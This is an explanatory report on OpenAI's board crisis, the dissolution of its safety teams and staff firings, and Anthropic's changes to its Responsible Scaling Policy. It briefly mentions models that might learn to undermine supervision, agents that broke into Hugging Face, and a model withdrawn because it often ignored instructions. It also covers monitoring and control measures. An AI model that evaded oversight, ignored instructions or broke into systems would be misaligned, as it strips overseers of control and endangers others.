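OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday, November 21. He had insisted that the old board leave and that a new one be "stable" and "work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024.

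### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

While Altman was trying to return, the directors considered a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI because of him. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday, and that it would have had Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

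The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever remembered that Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles. He was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He thought the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, though he could not remember anyone definitely arguing for it. The talks ended almost immediately.

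Sutskever did not know what the obstacles were, but Microsoft may have been one. According to Amodei, OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft let Microsoft block any merger. If that provision still applied, the board would have needed consent from Microsoft, which wanted Altman back. Few employees would have welcomed a merger either, since they were threatening to quit over a much smaller change.

In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer suggested a conflict of interest by asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Sutskever knew only vaguely about it. That association is a fair reason to ask who started the talks with Anthropic, but the proposal came after the dismissal, and nothing in Sutskever's testimony shows that the directors removed Altman to help Anthropic.

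A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have put much of frontier AI development under one management, somewhat like the single careful project that Demis Hassabis had wanted. It might have slowed the race between the two companies. It would also have given Amodei a great deal of power without the long negotiations over control that OpenAI's founders held in 2017.

### Why did the dismissal fail?

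The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but employees were free to leave rather than work for his successor. They had agreed in their contracts that the charter came before their shares, which may have stopped them from suing over lost profits but did not require them to stay.

Employees also had a lot of money at risk. OpenAI was arranging a sale in which they could sell shares to outside investors, and without its chief executive the company might not have found buyers at the same price. As Microsoft prepared to hire the staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. The letter to the board therefore isn't reliable evidence of what employees thought of Altman's honesty. Some no doubt admired him,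 some were protecting their savings, and many may have wanted to keep working with their colleagues. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his $4 billion.

Microsoft's offer mattered most because it removed the board's last threat. A nonprofit board that thinks its organization has become dangerous can normally refuse to continue. But OpenAI's researchers could have carried on at Microsoft, which had the computers and, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, the right to use everything OpenAI had developed short of AGI. If the board had held out, it would have kept an empty company while Altman built the same technology at Microsoft, which had no such charter, so anyone worried about AGI had good reason to prefer that he return to OpenAI.

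The directors weakened their position by not explaining the dismissal. Employees read that Altman had not been candid, but they could not tell what about. Murati, who knew a great deal, said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. But most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from her, and publishing them would probably have exposed her as the source.

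Toner was scathing about this, saying that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much she had contributed to the decision. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Both complaints have some merit. As chief technology officer, Murati could have given the decision credibility, but the directors should have secured her support before announcing it.

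The directors had also misjudged the staff. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Altman had spent years building loyalty among employees and investors. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

### What did the outside review find?

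Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that OpenAI published a summary but not the report itself.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". In *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, Gerut (2024) added that the directors did not let Altman respond to their concerns and did not realize how much the dismissal would destabilize the company.

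Some headlines overstated the investigation's findings by saying it had cleared Altman. Boards often dismiss executives they are not obliged to dismiss. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' November 17 statement, which accused Altman of a lack of candor, had accurately given their reasons, meaning that they sincerely held that view of him. OpenAI did not say in its summary whether the view was correct.

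The summary also said that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, since three of its six items involve safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors were alarmed by what Altman told them, or didn't tell them, about the reviews rather than by any particular model.

Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement, printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

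The argument has continued because the investigation's full findings remain secret. Altman told the New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". McCauley doubted that Taylor could judge Altman impartially, because Altman had known Taylor for a long time and had earlier proposed him for the board. Sutskever, who also spoke to the investigators, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. OpenAI could settle some of these disputes by publishing the full written report, if one exists.

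### Was the dispute about extinction, honesty or management?

Many people assumed in 2023 that the directors fired Altman because they feared AGI and he was building it too fast. An opinion article in Scientific American, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, pointed to a director's ties to effective altruism. Some of the sworn evidence fits that explanation. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to creating safe AGI. McCauley worried about weak oversight when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors did not care if everyone quit, as long as they kept his "hand" off AGI.

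Nobody has testified that the board wanted to stop a particular model or slow OpenAI's research. Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The directors could have ordered a more cautious strategy and dismissed him if he refused, but there is no sign that they tried.

Murati is the best witness for the management explanation. In September 2022 she gave Altman a written list of complaints, including that "constant panic" about projects and people produced chaos. She wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not care how it got there. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also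 said she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

Sutskever had a similar grievance. Part of his memo was about Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who later succeeded him as chief scientist. Sutskever believed that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This may well explain why he went to the board, but not why Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, since they had no jobs under him to protect.

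Their votes fit best with a dispute over honesty and oversight. Five of the six items McCauley confirmed are about Altman misleading people or keeping things from the board, and the sixth is about him obstructing the choice of new directors. The directors might have had the same complaints about an executive who ran a careful company but lied to them, though not about a reckless one who told them everything.

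Altman rejects this account. Under cross-examination, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a loss of trust. He said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Miscommunication could explain the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo, but it is harder to believe as the reason he didn't mention the startup fund, since he had ample time to do so.

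Altman's defenders have a better argument about the quality of the evidence. Sutskever admitted that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had written that Altman lost his previous job at Y Combinator for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, saying she heard it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap. He did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not contacted several people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but did not know whether they had. He told the lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

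This is a serious fault in a document that helped to remove a chief executive, and letting Altman respond might have exposed errors. But it weakens the memo more than the board's whole case. The outside directors knew independently of Sutskever that they had heard about ChatGPT from the internet and that Altman had concealed his ownership of the fund. Murati later repeated the GPT-4 Turbo story under oath as something Altman had said to her directly.

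The directors' fear of AGI still helps to explain why they acted. Most boards would tolerate an evasive chief executive who had just launched one of the fastest-growing products in history. These four thought Altman might soon be in charge of a technology that could endanger everyone, and that they would have to rely on his word about whether it was safe. Sutskever has since become more resigned about who will be in charge of AGI. He said in his deposition that this person will most likely be very good at handling power, and that the choice will be "like choosing between different politicians".

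## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams and their right to speak?

In July 2023, OpenAI put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge of a new team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. Altman was dismissed four months later, and Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman returned that November. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. It has since closed two other groups preparing for AGI, and in October 2026 it fired three safety researchers. Many of the people who left complained that OpenAI had neglected safety research, and some complained that they could not safely say so.

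### What was Superalignment meant to do?

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. Existing alignment methods relied on people to judge a model's answers. A person can tell whether a chatbot has summarized an article correctly, but would struggle to find a flaw that a superintelligence had hidden in a million lines of code.

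Leike and Sutskever planned to build an AI that was roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the harder problem. They gave themselves four years. First they had to make sure they could trust the AI. Other AI systems would help people judge its work, and automated searches would look for bad behavior and its causes inside the network. The team would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them.

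An AI good enough to do this research might also be good enough to fool the people checking it. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged in a footnote that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. The team published one well-known result, in December 2023. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 did considerably better than the weaker model on language tasks. This gave some hope that people could supervise a system that knew more than they did.

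According to a New Yorker investigation quoted by thezvi, Altman first talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but in the spring of 2023 he began to argue for a team inside OpenAI. Leike told the magazine that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

### Did the team get its computing power?

OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The New Yorker estimated that this could be worth more than $1 billion.

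The Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, according to six people familiar with its work (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra processors between budgets. The team's requests were small compared with the promise, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused them. Four people told the New Yorker that the team had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of it was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

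One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. Under the last reading, the team was roughly on schedule when OpenAI dissolved it, but a company with that plan would hardly have closed the team in its first year. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

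The promise covered only computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more. If that total had doubled by the spring of 2024, a team with 1 to 2 percent of it would have had the equivalent of 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 total, which is still less than 5 percent a year.

OpenAI had also promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", not to the Superalignment team alone, and it expected many teams to contribute. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as the commitment it had made the previous July. But the 2023 announcement described Superalignment's work as additional to making products like ChatGPT safer. Under Altman's broader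 version, OpenAI could count that product work too. It has not published figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept either commitment.

### Why did Jan Leike resign?

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for a long time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (Axios, 2024) quotes posts in which he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

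Five of Kahn's sources supported his account and said access to computing power got worse after the board tried to remove Altman. A sixth said the problem had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true. Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its budget, and after November he had no role in running it.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and answered that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theoretical ways to control future ones. This is a real disagreement about research. Testing current models produces evidence quickly, and nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist. But Leike's team worried about systems that people could no longer test reliably, and a company that waits until it has one may not have time to do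 the research.

OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other groups. It said it was integrating their work more deeply into its research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment research but left three months later for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He said he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish.

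OpenAI broke up the team at the same time. The team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage said he was handing some projects to Mission Alignment, a group that Joshua Achiam was setting up to keep the whole company focused on its mission.

Rosie Campbell, a member of AGI Readiness, testified about this for Musk in May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said the team had been particularly concerned that a few companies might control too much of the world's AI capability. She had watched OpenAI become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI gave her a chance to find another job inside the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted to do, and she left. She told the jury it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work. (The newspaper's account has OpenAI closing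 Superalignment at the end of 2024 as well, but that team had been gone since May.)

Her testimony matches what she said when she resigned. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported at the time that she was uneasy about how the culture had changed after important colleagues left and believed she could do more from outside.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether AI development needed massive computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products did, but said that such computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That may be true for her own team, which worked on policy, but Superalignment's whole plan depended on computing power, and its members complained that they could not get enough.

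The Mission Alignment team lasted about sixteen months. OpenAI closed it in February 2026, moved its six or seven members to other teams and made Achiam chief futurist. The company called this a routine reorganization.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for any one of the three closures, since fast-growing companies often rearrange teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, confirmed that the company let some former Superalignment researchers continue similar projects elsewhere in the organization. But a separate team has a leader who can argue for its budget and refuse other work. A researcher who joins a product group may have to set the same project aside when the group has a deadline.

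### How many safety researchers left, and why?

The most widely quoted count comes from Kokotajlo, who said in August 2024 that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The group had lost nearly half its people within several months, a very high rate for a research group.

Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was partly counting from outside, and the figure depends on who is classed as working on "AGI safety" rather than on the safety of current products. He did not give a departure rate for the rest of OpenAI, so the figure does not show whether safety researchers were leaving faster than other employees.

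Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" and suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, though he said he could not speak for all of them. Schulman, who was named in Goldman's article, wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who both worked on Superalignment, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a document about safety with outside researchers to get their comments.

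The reasons for more recent departures vary as much. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she compared the company to Facebook and worried about the "archive of human candor" its users had created. Her complaint about the company's values is serious but has little to do with superintelligence. A list of everyone who quit a laboratory "over safety" would probably include people who disagree about what the danger is.

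For these reasons, a departure is better evidence when the person describes something that others can check. Leike's complaint about computing power is useful because several colleagues confirmed it and gave figures. The number of departures is much weaker evidence, although losing half of a small field's specialists makes the remaining work harder, whatever their reasons for leaving.

### The exit agreements

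Until May 2024, OpenAI's former employees risked losing a great deal of money if they explained why they had left. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested, or became theirs, as they worked. When people left, OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging the ban. OpenAI could take back vested equity from anyone who broke the agreement, and it told employees they would also lose that equity if they refused to sign.

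This made it impossible to tell what a former employee's silence meant. William Saunders, who left Superalignment in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why. Four months later, he publicly accused the AI companies of silencing their employees.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he said he had expected this to lose him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Vox published the terms in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He offered to fix the agreement of any former employee who asked.

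Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Altman was responsible for the terms even if he signed them without reading them closely. The threat to their equity could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees releasing them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual. It also said it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

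### What did "A Right to Warn" ask for?

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI laboratories published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton. The other two were a former Google DeepMind employee and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

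The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked the companies for four commitments, parts of which California later wrote into law in Senate Bill 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

| Request | OpenAI's policy | California's SB 53 |
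|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it | Dropped the exit terms in May 2024, except mutual ones | Bans contracts that stop safety staff from making protected reports |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Set up a hotline and published a policy on raising concerns in 2024 | Requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and brief directors on the reports |
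| Freedom to criticize in public while protecting trade secrets | Says its staff may speak out; three researchers it fired dispute this | Gives no protection for speaking to the public |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Has made no such promise | Gives no protection for this |

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer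 outside the safety teams who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's older, more general protections.

The fourth request was the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who publishes confidential details may be wrong about the danger, or may help a competitor or a hacker. But if employees can never go to the public, the company and the regulators decide what everyone else finds out.

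### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

In September 2026, OpenAI seemed to have granted its staff much of the third request. Mikita Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang warned about rushing toward self-improving AI. On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people, and the Wall Street Journal identified them as Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

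OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three employees it fired had mishandled sensitive information, partly in work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job.

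The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They feared that the firings had damaged a culture in which people could disagree openly. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted Balesni as believing that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that all three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. The company answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

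OpenAI has not said which information the three researchers mishandled or who received it, so outsiders cannot judge the dispute. The timing is consistent with both sides' accounts. OpenAI had tolerated the researchers' public criticism for about three weeks, which is some evidence that criticism alone was not a firing offense. But a company that wants to remove a critic can usually find a rule the critic has broken, especially when the critic is a safety researcher who works with outsiders and handles sensitive material every day.

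SB 53 may not help Korbak even if his account is right, because METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague. The case shows why the letter's signers asked for an independent expert body. Outside evaluators need information from employees to do their work, and careful employees will share too little if the rules on what to share are vague.

### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after OpenAI announced the firings, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company. He helped write its preparedness framework, the policy that requires stricter safeguards for more capable models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

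Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Murati had defended this approach after the release of GPT-3 as a way to gain experience. Robinson argued that the failures were becoming more dangerous as the models became more capable, and that "The time for trial and error is over". He wanted precautions like those in nuclear power and aviation. But in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices".

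His background makes him a useful witness. He is not an engineer, and his team explained the models and their risks to the public. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) noted that he joined OpenAI in 2023 skeptical of both optimists and people predicting doom, and changed his mind while there. The site's editor, Josh Marshall, found him more credible for that reason, but suspected that anyone who works somewhere for three years absorbs some of its assumptions.

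OpenAI replied that it did not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. It had done both that autumn. Days before the essay appeared, it canceled the release of a model called Astra 6.1, which was unreliable and often ignored instructions, and launched a different model instead.

These decisions show that OpenAI can stop, which some of its critics doubted. They do not refute Robinson's argument, because a company that relies on trial and error also stops when it finds an error. He complained that OpenAI finds too many errors late, as with the agents that had already broken into Hugging Face.

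His comparison with aviation also applies to the dispute over speaking out. American pilots can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. Their regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Neither OpenAI's policy nor SB 53 gives AI researchers a similar independent body to report to.

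## Has Anthropic kept its founding promises?

Jan Leike and John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI four years earlier, and their supporters expected them to run a more careful laboratory. That expectation came partly from written commitments and partly from what supporters say employees told them. Anthropic has done safety research at the frontier, as it said it would, but it has withdrawn its most specific promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

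### What did Anthropic promise?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its broadest promise is in its certificate of incorporation, which commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The company repeated those words to prospective shareholders in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Almost any strategy could satisfy that wording. In a more specific 2023 essay, *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic argued that serious safety research needs the largest models, so building them was part of the plan from early on.

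Anthropic does not seem to have promised in writing to stay behind the frontier. In the essay, it said only that it avoided publishing work that merely made models more capable and that it had held back the first Claude for a while. Some early supporters thought it had promised more. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled challenging employees over what the commenter saw as a broken promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many of the employees disputed this, saying that any such promise had been vague, but that the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment and the commenter should hold Anthropic to it.

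This is one commenter's memory of private conversations, though the commenter counted more than a dozen. The commenter was replying to a writer who admitted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The employees had presented the policy as the firm promise, unlike the vague one, which is why people were so angry about what later happened to it.

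### How did the 2023 policy work?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the protections required for models with dangerous abilities. For example, if tests showed that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.

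Anthropic's old policy required it to stop if the protections were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause as part of the old policy.

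Making such a rule in advance is useful to a company because once a model is finished and a rival has released a similar one, everyone involved has a reason to judge the model safe enough. Employees compared the policy to Odysseus having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens when they sang. Anthropic's own board, however, could change the policy.

It has changed the policy eight times, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

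| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version, with safety levels, set tests and the pause |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the pause; replaced set tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split that threshold in two; dropped a promise to define each level's tests by the time Anthropic built models at the level below |
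| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the pause; added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Revised the research threshold; noted that Anthropic might still choose to pause |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
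| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the research threshold; guaranteed full risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to everyone with regular clearance |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and several of the reasons are good. It found, for example, that assessing models every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. But the 2024 and 2025 revisions mostly gave the company more discretion. The first version required stricter protections for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. The second required only further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this ability was less dangerous than it first thought. Anthropic may have been right, but a limit is a weak constraint if the company can reconsider it when a model gets close.

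### Why did Anthropic remove the pause?

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explained the decision as a collective action problem, in which no one company can produce the result that all of them need. The old policy had committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

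The new policy has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standards are in the second column, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company's own safety goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", which it will grade itself on.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research:

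- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- **Everyone else is careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

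Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, and the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests that this is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic added in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to its managers.

The rewrite did add some useful duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These rules make it unlikely that the company wanted only to escape scrutiny.

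Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken expectations. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. He asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic did not break the policy that was in force. It amended the policy openly, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, a situation the company wrote "has not yet arisen". Announcing the change early was more honest than waiting until a pause was due. But the founders knew in 2023 that they had competitors, since competition was their reason for building frontier models. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would mean falling behind, and Anthropic withdrew its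 promise because that looked likely to happen.

### When does AI research count as automated?

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research soon put the new policy to the test. Progress that fast could bring every other danger sooner than anyone could prepare for it. In February Anthropic defined the threshold as a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By July it had replaced this with two alternatives. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

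1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate. It compares the new rate both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff or more computers.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

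Anthropic measures progress by multiplication, so doubling the rate of progress squares the year's gain. Suppose that in a normal year a laboratory uses 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. At double speed, it would fit two such years into one and achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold one.

The July revision also excluded a case that the earlier wording might have covered. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools kept it steady, then AI would have doubled the rate compared with having no AI. Anthropic would not count that, because steady progress gives little reason to expect runaway progress. This exclusion makes the threshold harder to reach, so Anthropic's November announcement that it had reached the threshold deserves more weight.

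### What did Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic made the announcement in a document for people thinking of buying its shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the passage:

| Filing date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
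| November 10 | It had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that no current model exceeded the threshold. A day earlier, in the safety report for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where research is heading. Basing the decision on a forecast is also sensible, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, researchers have already built the models that produced it.

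Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so statements made there are better evidence than a blog post. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, and rapid progress, though alarming, also attracts investors. In the November 17 version, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise $56 billion to $63 billion.

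In 2023 Anthropic wrote that if AI proved too dangerous to control, its job would be to "sound the alarm". The threshold is an early warning, not proof of that danger. Still, two days later Zinner found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had said it would publish more about the acceleration soon.

### What did the policy then require?

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to do five things under version 3.4:

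- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or models;
- test systematically whether its models behave as intended, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
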